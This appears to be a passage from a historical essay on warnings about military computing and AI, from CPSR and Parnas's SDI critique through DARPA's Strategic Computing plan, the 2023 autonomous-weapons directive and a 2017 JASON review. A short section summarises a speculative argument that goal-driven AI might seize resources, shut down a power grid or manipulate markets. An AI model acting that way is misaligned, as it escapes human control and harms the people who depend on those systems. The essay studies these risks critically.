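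The false alarms probably added to that fear. In an early newspaper advertisement, CPSR warned that "computer failure or human error, singly or in combination", the same possibilities NORAD's commander had left open after November 1979, could start a nuclear war by accident. The Public Sphere Project's later notice of the group's closure, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, says instead that CPSR was founded to question DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. CPSR did criticise that programme, but it cannot have been the original reason, because DARPA launched it in 1983, after CPSR was founded.

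Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, knew military computing firsthand from his work on SAGE, the Air Force's air defence network. Others had chosen Xerox partly because they could do research there without pressure to seek DARPA funding. Xerox's managers did not support the activism, but they did not threaten anyone over it. People elsewhere had more to lose, and Finn and DuPont report that some members missed professional opportunities because the military funded so much of computer science.

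CPSR's members disagreed about what kind of argument to make. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman often led discussions of whether they should call military computing wrong or only argue that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on the technical limits of computers, because members could speak about these as experts. His approach shaped CPSR's early work. A general can dismiss a programmer's views on nuclear strategy more easily than their views on software. But someone who objects to a weapon only because it is unreliable has no objection left if engineers make it reliable.

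CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had used doctors' professional standing to oppose nuclear war. Its early rules defined its work as education and barred it from lobbying for specific laws. Members wrote articles, published a newsletter and toured the country with a slide show. By 1988–89 the group had grown to 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members. Most of its warnings were addressed to the public and other computer scientists. But because they were about particular military systems, an official would have found them easier to answer than Weizenbaum's general criticism.

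### Borning's questions about accidental war

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, worked on false alerts with CPSR. In *Communications of the ACM*, Borning (1987) asked whether a computer failure in either country's warning system could start a war, what risks came with putting nuclear forces on alert, and whether a country could responsibly adopt "launch-on-warning", a policy of firing its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any warheads land. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, his chapter on the same subject, begins its account of the false alerts with the alarm of 3 June 1980.

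That alarm is useful evidence on all three questions. It put bomber crews on alert but did not start a war, because people compared the screens with the sensors and did not believe the screens. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and respond with their own, an unnamed American defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

A launch-on-warning policy would have made the alarm more dangerous. The conference on 3 June ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real missile from the Soviet Union would have landed, although officers had stopped believing the data much earlier. According to Gates, the President had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so he might have had to decide while the numbers on the screens were still changing.

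The argument for launching early is that a country that waits may lose its missiles in their silos. American planners had recently added a launch-under-attack option to the nuclear war plan when Odom, the White House aide who telephoned Brzezinski in November 1979, objected to it that year. In a memo later published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. He raised this concern two years before CPSR's first discussions.

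The Soviet Union went further towards automation in the 1980s with Perimeter. If nuclear weapons were exploding and the political and military leaders could not be reached, a few officers in a bunker could set off a largely automatic retaliation. Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, since Soviet leaders could expect retaliation even if they died, but it also left very few people who could notice a mistake.

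### What a proof of correctness leaves out

A programmer can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which is a description of what the program should do. Smith's essay "The Limits of Correctness" explains that this is not enough, because people write the specification with some picture of the world in mind, and the proof does not show that the picture is right.

Another false alarm illustrates the point. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Suppose, with invented figures for the radar, that it sends out a pulse every 0.05 seconds. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, and they have to go to the object and back, so the specification tells the program to calculate

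distance = 300,000 × (seconds since the last pulse) ÷ 2

An echo that arrives 0.01 seconds after a pulse means the object is 1,500 kilometres away. The specification also requires a warning if a large object at that distance is not on a list of known satellites. A programmer writes the program and proves that it always calculates the distance correctly and gives the warning when it should.

The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so its echo takes 2.56 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent out 51 more pulses, the last of them 0.01 seconds ago. The program measures 0.01 seconds, calculates a distance of 1,500 kilometres and reports an attack, exactly as the specification requires. The specification treats every echo as coming from the latest pulse, which is correct only for objects within 7,500 kilometres. The proof that the program meets its specification is still valid, because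 the mistake is in the specification.

Once people know about the Moon, they can add it to the specification, but they cannot prove that they have thought of everything. NORAD's line checks had a similar weakness, because nobody had allowed for a fault that would turn a test message into a report of 200 missiles. The receiving computers correctly displayed the number they received.

Smith's argument applies to every program, including those that control aircraft and hospital equipment. People reasonably trust those programs, mainly because engineers test them in real conditions, find out what they forgot and correct it. By mid-1980 the warning system's operators had similarly learned from thousands of real signals that turned out to be harmless. The argument is therefore most serious for a system that nobody can test in the conditions it is meant for.

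### Parnas resigns from the missile defence panel

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, aimed to develop automatic defences to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. *Computing, research, and war*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the task for computer scientists as designing a system that finds and destroys targets "basically in real-time and without human intervention".

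CPSR called SDI "an armed early warning system". The comparison is a good one because people spent half an hour dealing with a false report in June 1980, and an automatic defence would have had to act on it within minutes. A false alarm in a defence would not necessarily have been as bad as a mistaken nuclear launch, since the interceptors would have been firing at missiles that did not exist. But Soviet officers would have seen American weapons firing in space and would have had to guess why.

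David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, sat on the panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned in 1985 because he had concluded that the programme could not achieve its stated goals. CPSR circulated a series of papers in which he explained his reasons, although he did not share all of its objections to computers in nuclear weapons research.

One reason was that nobody could test the software realistically, because that would need a full Soviet attack with everything the attackers had invented to defeat the defence. Simulations would contain only the tricks the American designers had thought of.

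The missile defence system would also have to work in its first battle, because repairs afterwards would come too late. Large programs usually become reliable because people use them, find errors and repair them, and a repair can fail too. After 3 June 1980 NORAD wrote a check to catch a specific fault. The check failed three days later, and NORAD tried something else.

Finally, nobody could write a trustworthy specification. Smith's problem was harder here than when the Moon confused a radar, because Soviet engineers would have studied the defence and designed missiles and decoys to break its assumptions.

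Parnas did not think AI methods would help. An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists, and no specialist has ever defended a country against a mass missile attack. A program that learns needs examples, and none exist. In 1964, Norbert Wiener had made nearly the same point about atomic war.

Parnas's resignation letter also criticised the panel. According to Finn and DuPont, he wrote that he could see "the dollar figures dazzling everyone" at the early meetings, and that some speakers "could not hide their delight" at the endless technical challenges of an unattainable goal. If he was right, some of the experts best able to judge the programme had a reason to want it to continue, though that does not make their technical opinions wrong. By 1985 Parnas also had a public position of his own to defend.

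Parnas's argument is strongest against Reagan's original goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. If a defence stopped 99 per cent of 2,000 attacking warheads, 20 would still arrive. But a defence that stopped only half might make an attacker hesitate, because he could not predict which warheads would get through. A supporter could therefore accept much of what Parnas wrote and argue for a more modest system. That system would still need testing, though a partial failure would matter less to a country that had not relied on it completely.

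### The official answer

Parnas had taken his warning to the missile defence programme and received a formal answer. The Eastport group, which considered how to organise the programme's computing, argued for a looser, decentralised design in which separate parts of the defence would work more independently, so that the whole system did not depend on one enormous program.

An invented calculation shows why this might help. Suppose that a single program controls the entire defence and has a 10 per cent chance of failing completely in battle. Now divide the defence among ten stations, each with its own 10 per cent chance of failure. If the failures are independent, an average of nine stations will work, and the chance of losing all ten is

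0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

Smaller programs are also easier to test one at a time. However, stations that communicate less may waste some shots by firing at the same missile.

The calculation assumes that the stations fail independently. If all ten run the same program, an error that stops one will probably stop them all, and the chance of total failure returns to 10 per cent. Even if different teams wrote the ten programs, they would work from the same information about Soviet missiles, so an unexpected decoy could fool every station at once. A shared fault of this kind occurred in June 1980, when one faulty machine sent false numbers to screens at several command posts. A second screen might have seemed to confirm the first because it showed the same machine's output.

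Supporters of a looser design conceded an important part of Parnas's criticism, that depending on one tightly connected program was dangerous. Their answer was better than the one Samuel had given Wiener in 1960, because they proposed changing the machine instead of arguing about whether machines have intentions. But decentralising a defence does not make it possible to test the whole system realistically or to try again after a failure, and the designers still do not know what the enemy will do.

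It also left open who would decide to fire. Dividing the computing among many stations could make human control harder, because one commander would have to supervise all of them in the few minutes available. Parnas had mostly questioned whether the system would work, so a reply about its structure was reasonable, but it did not address other people's fear that machines would take the decision away from commanders.

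The programme continued after the exchange, even though its computing adviser had called its goals unattainable. Finn and DuPont put its cost at $22 billion over eight years, far below the estimates of $400 billion to $800 billion for a complete defence.

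## 1983 to 1993: the Strategic Computing programme and its critics

In the year that Reagan called for a missile defence, DARPA proposed a new generation of computers that might help to run one. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (28 October 1983), describes machines that could see, understand speech, plan and reason, and do complex tasks "with little human intervention, or even with complete autonomy". The planners also wrote at length about why war is hard for computers. Their account shows what the agency's officials understood before they spent the money, whereas much of the evidence for earlier periods comes from interviews officials gave decades later.

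### Selling the programme

In *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the programme, Roland and Shiman call Robert Kahn its visionary and Robert Cooper its salesman. Kahn ran IPTO, DARPA's computing office, and Cooper had directed DARPA since July 1981. According to *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019), which draws on Roland's work, Kahn gave way to Cooper on how to frame the plan. In the version they published, three military applications would "pull" the research by setting requirements for it to meet.

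Edward Feigenbaum, whose first AI contract from DARPA had been little more than a handshake, told a House committee in June 1983 that reasoning machines were inevitable and "the manifest destiny of computing". One congressional staff member suggested that the agency spend substantially more than it had requested.

The planners gave these costs for the first three years, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | Share of three-year total |
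|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 | 16% |
| Technology base (software, computer designs, chips) | 26 | 50 | 83 | 54% |
| Infrastructure (equipment, networks, chip-making services) | 16 | 27 | 36 | 27% |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3% |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 | 100% |

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on Strategic Computing over five years. It wanted to create 15 to 20 research communities, each with at least 100 professionals, and estimated that they would cost nearly $150 million a year at the peak. That is roughly $75,000 to $100,000 a person per year, which seems reasonable for engineers who needed expensive computers.

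Only 16 per cent of the money for these years was for the military applications. This fits Haigh's view that AI researchers used military purposes to pay for work they wanted to do anyway. But DARPA planned to spend much more on the applications in the late 1980s, and intended them to determine what the other researchers worked on. The vision researchers, for example, had to guide a military vehicle by set dates, which was a more definite goal than any Licklider had given his laboratories.

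### The radar that lost four aircraft

DARPA's main argument for machine intelligence was that existing military computers were too rigid. Its planners gave the example of a radar, used by both sides in a recent war, that was supposed to follow any manoeuvre an aircraft made. One side sent in groups of four aircraft, which came over the horizon together and then suddenly split in four directions. The radar aimed at the middle of the group, jittered, and lost all four.

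Some invented positions show why. Suppose the four aircraft start together at the point (0, 0), and shortly afterwards each has flown 2 kilometres, one to the east, one to the west, one to the north and one to the south. Their average position is

((2 − 2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, (0 + 0 + 2 − 2) ÷ 4) = (0, 0)

The radar was therefore pointing at the one place all the aircraft had left. Anyone watching the screen could have seen what to do, but the troops had no way to tell the computer. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out to the radars, which took several days.

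DARPA thought expert systems would help because they store knowledge as separate rules that people can change quickly. A soldier might add the rule "if a group splits up, track each aircraft separately", which would have been better than waiting for a flight from home. But somebody would still have had to notice the trick, understand it and write the rule after the first four aircraft had got through. The planners described such systems as "adaptive", but in this example the system would have relied on people to update it.

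### A vehicle, an assistant and an adviser

#### The Army's vehicle

The first application was a robot vehicle for the Army that would cross 50 kilometres of open country on its own, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan a route from a digital map, avoid obstacles, identify targets and report back. DARPA listed "weapons delivery" among the missions such vehicles could support.

The planners were frank about how far away this was. One university's experimental robot had to compute for 15 minutes for every metre it moved along a corridor. A person walks a metre in about 0.7 seconds, so the robot would have needed a computer nearly 1,300 times as fast to move at walking pace, and one 15,000 times as fast to travel at 60 kilometres an hour. Open country is also harder to interpret than a corridor. DARPA wanted a computer that could do all this, weighed no more than 500 pounds and used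 less than a kilowatt of power.

Under DARPA's timetable, the vision system was to recognise simple terrain and crude objects by 1986, match landmarks to maps by 1988, handle complex terrain by 1990, and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992. DARPA set these targets up to nine years ahead, although Les Earnest of Stanford had complained in the 1970s that nobody could schedule discoveries.

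#### The pilot's associate

The Air Force would get an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, who often had more information and more switches than they could manage. The assistant would understand spoken commands, watch the aircraft's systems and take over routine chores. It would act on its own only as the pilot had instructed beforehand, for instance by adjusting the controls in a particular way if the wing was damaged. DARPA wrote that the assistant would complement the pilot, not replace him, and planned to test it by comparing pilots' performance in mock combat with and without it.

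The planners also wanted the assistants to automatically exchange some of what they had learned. If one aircraft's assistant learned to recognise a new missile, the others would be able to recognise it too. But mistakes would also spread. An assistant that wrongly learned to ignore a certain signal could pass this on to the whole squadron, and pilots would then not discover the error by comparing their assistants, because all of them would ignore the signal. DARPA did not discuss this problem in the plan.

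#### The Navy's battle manager

The third application was a system to advise the commander of a group of warships around an aircraft carrier. It would show him the positions of all the forces and suggest the enemy's possible intentions, ranked by likelihood. It would then propose courses of action, simulate each one and explain which looked best. After the commander had chosen, it would write the orders, send them out and compare events with its forecast. At the end of each phase of the battle, it would revise its rules based on the results.

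This is close to the war machine that Wiener had warned about in 1960, since it would learn from experience and score plans by criteria people had given it, such as protecting its own ships, damaging the enemy and obeying the rules of engagement. The important difference is that a commander would make the choice, and the system would have to show him the reasons for its recommendations. Buchanan had proposed much the same safeguard in his reply to Weizenbaum, and DARPA's planners presented explanation as one of the great advantages of expert systems over "black boxes". Whether the safeguard would work depended on how much time the commander had to consider the reasons.

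### What DARPA wrote about relying on machines

The planners reported that commanders were "particularly concerned" about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when the rules of engagement might change quickly. They called missile defence an extreme case. Because it would have to react so fast, they thought it likely that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". They added that the factors affecting the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable.

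DARPA had recognised that war would be unpredictable and that people might have no time to intervene in the most dangerous part of it. These were the two facts that most troubled its critics. The planners concluded that the country needed much better computers. They did not consider in the plan whether the country should avoid building weapons that left people no time to intervene, though that was a decision for the President and the Pentagon more than for a research agency.

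They also argued for the new systems, writing that these would help to defend against "massed forces" and so make a major war less likely. In 1983 that phrase would have suggested the Soviet army in Europe. Presumably they meant that a country able to stop a large conventional attack is less likely to suffer one, and less likely to need nuclear weapons if it does. The argument is serious, but it supports the vehicle and the battle manager better than it supports an automatic missile defence, where a mistake could itself start a major war.

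The plan's evaluation section includes speed tests for computers, performance targets for vision and speech, and the armed services' usual methods for evaluating the finished applications. DARPA did not include a separate test of how the machines would behave in a situation their designers had not foreseen, although the radar's failure in such a situation was its main example.

A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was also considering how best to use the new machines. Its chairman, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, had reviewed Weizenbaum's book sympathetically in 1976. He was well placed to raise Weizenbaum's concerns, but the Pentagon had asked him only how to use machine intelligence. *Computing, research, and war* records that the panel recommended several further applications with a high military payoff, including ballistic missile defence.

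### The assessment by Ornstein, Smith and Suchman

Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman of CPSR, the computer scientists' group founded out of fear of nuclear war, published a detailed criticism of the plan in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985. Computers and People (1985) reprinted it a few months later. Part of the audience had walked out of a dining hall in 1972 when that magazine's editor, Edmund Berkeley, spoke against military work, and his readers were probably more open to the criticism than the Pentagon was.

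The three wrote that they did not object to research on AI or to military projects as such. They objected to automatic decisions in critical military situations, and their case can be set out in four steps:

1. Any computer system can respond properly only to a limited range of situations.
2. People deal with the unexpected by drawing on a huge stock of ordinary experience, and nobody can tell beforehand which part of it they will need.
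3. Nobody knows how to write all of that experience down as rules, so an expert system is liable to react strangely to events its designers did not foresee.
4. War is full of such events, as DARPA itself had emphasised.

Their example was a person giving a friend directions to a house. The person does not have to mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend will know how to deal with them. They thought the expert systems of the day had less common sense than a small child.

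Suppose, for example, that the battle manager treats an aircraft as hostile if it is flying fast towards the carrier, is below 500 metres and is not sending the signal that identifies it as friendly. One of the carrier's own aircraft returns badly damaged, flying fast and low with a failed transmitter. It meets all three conditions, so the system reports an attack and accurately explains its reasoning. An officer who had heard the pilot say ten minutes earlier that he had been hit would hold his fire. The designers could add a rule about damaged aircraft, but then an enemy pilot could pretend that his aircraft was damaged.

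Ornstein and his colleagues supported their argument with the false alarms in the missile warning system. Each time, people had used their judgement and had just enough time to do so. Some of the paper's details were out of date or doubtful, but its point about time did not depend on them. For example, it repeated the story that an operator had mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, although NORAD never established what had gone wrong.

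They also argued that DARPA's reasoning was circular. Faster battles had made commanders depend on computers, but the computers could not cope with surprises, so commanders had to fall back on people. People could not keep up without computers, so DARPA wanted to build better ones. The critics thought that in some situations there might be no way to make reliable decisions, "with computers or with humans". This argument is the hardest of theirs to answer, because it does not depend on how good AI becomes. If a commander has two minutes and the evidence is ambiguous, a more intelligent machine will not make the evidence any clearer.

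These critics were less careful about what DARPA had proposed. They claimed that the plan encouraged people to think machines could largely or totally replace human judgement in critical decisions. This was a fair reading of the missile defence passage, but not of the battle manager, which left the choice to the commander. They also quoted a phrase about accepting "high-level goal statements" as if it described the pilot's associate, when DARPA had written it about autonomous vehicles. This made the associate sound more independent than it was.

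The critics' argument about common sense is also limited, because it applies only to systems built from rules that people write down. It does not rule out another kind of machine acquiring common sense. Even an imperfect machine can be worth having. If tired officers misjudge one aircraft in fifty and a program misjudges one in a hundred, a navy might sensibly want the program's advice. The critics could have replied that officers make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a program may make the same one at the same moment.

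### Cooper's answer to the senators

Cooper, DARPA's director, had faced a similar warning in the Senate in April 1984, several months before the assessment appeared. Ornstein and his colleagues quoted the exchange from the *Los Angeles Times*. Cooper was testifying with George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, and James Abrahamson, the general who ran the missile defence programme. They acknowledged that a laser in space would have to fire at Soviet missiles so soon after launch that the White House might have no time to decide, and a computer might have to decide instead.

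Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the decision. "I certainly haven't," Keyworth said. Senator Joseph Biden then asked what would happen if the President made a mistake and provoked a real Soviet attack. Cooper interrupted him: "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

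Few of the warnings in this history reached a funder so directly. Biden raised the danger of accidental war in public with Cooper, and he was a member of Congress, which funded Cooper's agency. Cooper's answer was poor, because a computer that might stop a President from pressing the wrong button still cannot tell him whether an attack is real if its own sensors are wrong. The remark may have been a joke or a clumsy improvisation, and it comes from one newspaper report rather than a statement of policy. When Cooper presented Strategic Computing, he had described the more modest aim of building machines to help people control complex military systems.

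The critics took his remark as proof that even officials close to the field had too much faith in computers. They also blamed researchers for this, saying that AI scientists had exaggerated to get grants and then quietly redefined words to fit whatever their programs could do, including "reasoning" and "understanding", which DARPA's plan used freely.

### Complaints about money and universities

Some critics objected to the programme on economic grounds rather than out of fear. In *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books*, Newman (1984) told an online discussion group for AI researchers about an article by Emma Rothschild, who taught at MIT. She had used the programme as an example of misdirected economic policy under Reagan. She argued that the money could be better spent, but did not discuss machines in command of weapons.

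Others feared that the programme would harm computer science. DARPA was by then the largest single source of money for the field in the United States, and hundreds of university posts in the field were vacant. The planners had foreseen this difficulty and intended to give most of the engineering to industry, partly to avoid what they called a "dangerous depletion" of the universities. In a later brochure, however, DARPA expected the number of graduate students on its projects to double in each of the next two years. Critics complained that the agency was buying up academic research.

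Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also warned that DARPA would no longer let researchers follow their own course, but would bind them to military goals and strict timetables. This fairly described the planners' intentions. Whether the change was bad depends on how one judges the 1960s, when the laboratories had great freedom and some used it to work on chess programs.

Several critics wrote for people outside the field. The magazine Science for the People (1985) carried an article on the programme in its computing issue. Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, recalls writing an article for *The Atlantic* in June 1985 that used missile defence to explain AI and unreliable software. He believes no popular magazine had covered the problem before. These articles may have worried voters, and through them Congress, but they were not written for the officials who chose the projects.

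### Were the researchers responsible?

In *Computing, research, and war* (1989), Beusmans and Wieckert examined researchers' own part in military work by comparing missile defence with the projects that had produced the atomic and hydrogen bombs. Computing specialists had played a supporting role in those projects, organising the calculations the physicists needed. Beusmans and Wieckert argued that computer scientists could no longer leave the moral questions to the physicists, because the Pentagon now expected them to do a major part of the work.

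The planners had written that the vision research would be useful for cruise missiles and for weapons that find their own targets after launch. DARPA also hoped for many civilian products, and a researcher could truthfully say that he was only studying vision and that a program able to recognise a tree could guide an ambulance as well as a tank. But scientists who took the money after October 1983 could read about the military uses themselves, whereas Wiener had had to guess what a missile company would do with his mathematics.

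A vision researcher could not know whether his work would end up in a weapon, whether that weapon would prevent a war or cause one, or whether somebody else would have done the work a year later. His position was harder than that of the locksmith in a parable Berkeley printed, who is hired by a stranger to open a lock and never asks why, though one question would have told him. But the researcher did know who was paying and what they hoped to get. Someone who thought those hopes reasonable could take the contract with a clear conscience, and someone who agreed with CPSR could at least have refused to work on systems that fired without a person's approval. The plan was detailed enough for him to identify many of those projects.

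### What the money bought

The programme lasted ten years and cost over $1 billion, according to War on the Rocks. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes it as an attempt to advance many technologies at once. Much of its spending went on equipment and services. For example, chip designers could send their designs over a network to a factory and get chips back. The programme also supported computers with many processors working in parallel, such as the Connection Machine.

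The Army's vehicle learned to follow a road with its cameras at a test site near Denver, and later crossed some open country, but it did not come close to a 50-kilometre reconnaissance mission. DARPA ended the project before the date it had set for that goal. In their account of the vehicle, Roland and Shiman write of "the tyranny of the demonstration", a familiar problem with milestones. An engineer who has to impress visitors by a set date will make the vehicle follow one particular road rather than investigate why it fails on others.

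The best-known success was DART, a program that helped officers plan the transport of troops and equipment. The armed forces used it during the build-up to the Gulf War of 1991, and DARPA officials later claimed that it had repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI. That claim is difficult to check because it requires estimating the cost of delays that did not happen. CPSR had least reason to fear this kind of military AI, since people had hours or days to examine its plans and a bad plan would misdirect equipment. DART's success does not refute the critics, who had objected to automatic decisions in a crisis, but it shows that a military program could be very useful without making such decisions.

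### Why DARPA moved away from AI

Cooper left DARPA in July 1985 and Kahn in September, so both of the programme's founders had gone within two years of the plan. If a critic had persuaded Cooper with the February 1985 article, Cooper would have had five months to act on it. Roland and Shiman list seven DARPA directors during the programme, including one acting director. The computing office changed heads almost as often, and it changed its name twice.

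The mathematician Jack Schwartz took over the office in November 1987. He doubted that AI was close to important results and cut its funding. After he left in 1989, his successors put more emphasis on fast parallel computers. Several federal agencies were then planning a joint effort in high-performance computing, which Congress wrote into law in 1991. Strategic Computing gradually merged into this effort, which Roland and Shiman call the programme's "disappearance".

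The timing makes it unlikely that the critics caused the change. They were most active in 1984 and 1985, when the budget was due to triple from its first-year level. The cuts to AI came later, under a manager who thought the research was not working. If DARPA had accepted CPSR's argument, it would probably have limited what machines could decide, required a person's approval before they fired, or paid for research on how systems fail in unexpected situations. Instead it bought faster computers, which did not address the problem the critics had described.

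The two explanations partly overlap. CPSR had chosen to argue about technical limits, and the claim that AI cannot handle the unexpected is a reason both to fear AI weapons and to stop funding the research. Schwartz could have accepted that claim without sharing any of the group's worries about nuclear war. When he cut the budget, the danger of badly designed intelligent weapons receded for a time, but nobody at DARPA had to accept that it was a danger. Whoever next had working machines would still have to settle the underlying disagreement about automation.

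The critics may have influenced people in ways that left no record. Roland and Shiman could also have missed a memo about CPSR, because they never got complete access to DARPA's files, even though they wrote their history under contract to the agency. They thought officials couldn't see why historians wanted some of the documents, not that staff were hiding anything, and they found better ones in former employees' garages and attics.

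The programme had become controversial enough to make officials cautious. In the mid-1990s a new head of the office, Howard Frank, decided to stop paying for the history of the programme. By Roland's account, Frank reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it.

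## 1993 to 2026: defence agencies after industry took the lead

### How private money overtook the Pentagon's

DARPA's projects in this period often began well and ended up in a company. In 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert within a set time, and no vehicle finished. A Stanford team won a $2 million prize the following year. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015) describes this contest and a less happy case in robotics. Google bought SCHAFT, the top-scoring team in DARPA's robotics trials of December 2013, and the team chose to fund itself. Because the team no longer needed DARPA's money, DARPA lost the power that sponsors had always drawn from controlling next year's budget.

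The shift to neural networks with many layers favoured companies even more. The Defense Department asked JASON, the group of scientists that had reviewed AI for Heilmeier in the 1970s, to explain the shift. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes how these networks, a decades-old idea, suddenly began to work well around 2010. They needed fast graphics processors and huge collections of labelled examples, such as images and web searches, and internet companies had both. JASON found that, increasingly, only large organisations with such resources could do the most advanced research.

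In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Strategic Computing, DARPA's largest AI programme of the 1980s, had cost a little over $1 billion in ten years. Inflation explains part of the difference, and a company has expenses besides research, but one share sale still brought in many times what DARPA had spent on the programme. In its AI strategy, issued in January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, had already proposed to make use of the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were putting into AI.

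### The directive on autonomous weapons

In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09*, which set rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Its central sentence required designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept that sentence. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the new version "a clarification, not a major change".

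Under the 2023 directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, although it may find targets, rank them and time the shot.

The directive sets these requirements for both kinds:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior".
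- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.
- Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- After the weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes that call for new tests.

Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before anyone uses them in the field. By then the developers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

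Much of the directive would have been familiar to the critics of the 1980s. It calls for tests for unforeseen behaviour, which DARPA had left out of its plan for Strategic Computing. The drafters may have read those critics or reached the same view from their own experience with weapons.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities, including the phrase "appropriate levels" of judgment. The vagueness is defensible, since a torpedo and a gun that shoots down incoming missiles need different amounts of supervision. But suppose a program proposes 120 targets an hour and one officer has to approve each of them, which gives him 30 seconds per target. Because he makes the selection, the weapon is only semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. He has a general duty to use judgment, but the directive sets no minimum time for it.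 Wiener had raised this problem of speed in 1960.

The exceptions to the senior review raise the same problem. A supervised weapon can skip the review if it defends a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack and fires only at objects, not people. This means that weapons can skip the review in the situations where operators have the least time to decide. The exception is sensible because a crew under missile attack may die waiting for a human decision, and shooting down a missile is less dangerous than attacking a town. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

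The drafters defined minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. They added that it did not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

### Loss of control in a military journal

In April 2015, *Joint Force Quarterly*, the National Defense University's journal for officers and officials, published an article in which Eshelman and Derrick took seriously the possibility that machines might come to work against people.

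They pointed out that computer worms had already damaged economies and defence networks by following simple goals that people had given them. A much more capable program with a goal might do worse, they argued, even without malice. They drew on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who expected almost any goal-driven system to use its resources efficiently, protect them, acquire more and look for better ways to reach its goal. A program might, for example, shut down a power grid that people needed but it did not, or manipulate financial markets to pay for satellite time.

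This argument is close to Wiener's about the badly chosen goal, but it also explains why many different goals could lead to the same kind of trouble. It is speculative, and Eshelman and Derrick acknowledge that machines might never reach human intelligence or might turn out friendly. The worms they cited are weak evidence about programs that get out of hand by accident, because people designed those worms to spread.

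Eshelman and Derrick noticed that Cyber Command, which defends the military's networks, focused on human hackers rather than artificial agents. They also doubted that one country could slow AI research alone. They asked the Defense Department to set up a working group with industry on goal-driven agents, and called for basic research on how to express ethics to a machine. Their request appeared where defence officials might read it, unlike Good's 1970 proposal for an association.

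The 2023 directive created a different working group. It advises on particular autonomous weapons, and all its members must be government employees or serving officers.

### What the Pentagon asked JASON

In January 2015 many scientists and businessmen signed an open letter on AI. JASON describes it as a warning of dire consequences, and quotes a signatory, the physicist Stephen Hawking, as telling the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The letter was addressed to the public, but the Pentagon's research office mentioned it by name when commissioning the JASON study, and asked whether people could trust such machines to do what they wanted.

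In the same document, the office wrote that it "must develop the science base" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that can do any intellectual task a person can. It was therefore asking about a danger in something it hoped to build, whereas Heilmeier's review in the 1970s had mainly concerned whether AI was useful.

JASON gave two answers. To most computer scientists, it reported, the supposed threats to human existence seemed "at best uninformed". Its reasoning went roughly like this:

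1. The fears are about AGI, with goals and intentions of its own.
2. The recent progress had come in particular tasks, such as recognising faces or playing Go.
3. There was therefore a revolution in AI but no sign of one in AGI.

JASON recommended that the department keep its AGI research "modest" and put more into AI that helps people do their jobs.

The third step was a fair reading of the evidence in 2017, but it looks much weaker now. The scientists expected the new methods to affect AGI "only modestly", yet within a decade companies had used neural networks to build general-purpose models that converse, write programs and analyse data. This removes JASON's main reason for not worrying, though it does not prove Hawking right, since a machine can be general without being dangerous. Wiener's war machine also needed neither general intelligence nor intentions of its own to be dangerous.

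JASON was much closer to the critics on reliability. It told the department that methods for checking whether AI systems work as intended were immature. A large neural network fits a shape in millions of dimensions, and nobody has good intuitions about where the fit goes wrong. JASON also warned that test scores can hide the errors that matter. If one program's only errors in 1,000 pictures are ten tanks mistaken for trucks, and another's are ten school buses mistaken for tanks, both are 99 per cent accurate, although the second program's errors are more serious. JASON advised testers to probe "outside the boundary of expected behavior", and wanted the department to help turn AI into a proper branch of engineering.

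### Google's employees and DARPA's explanations

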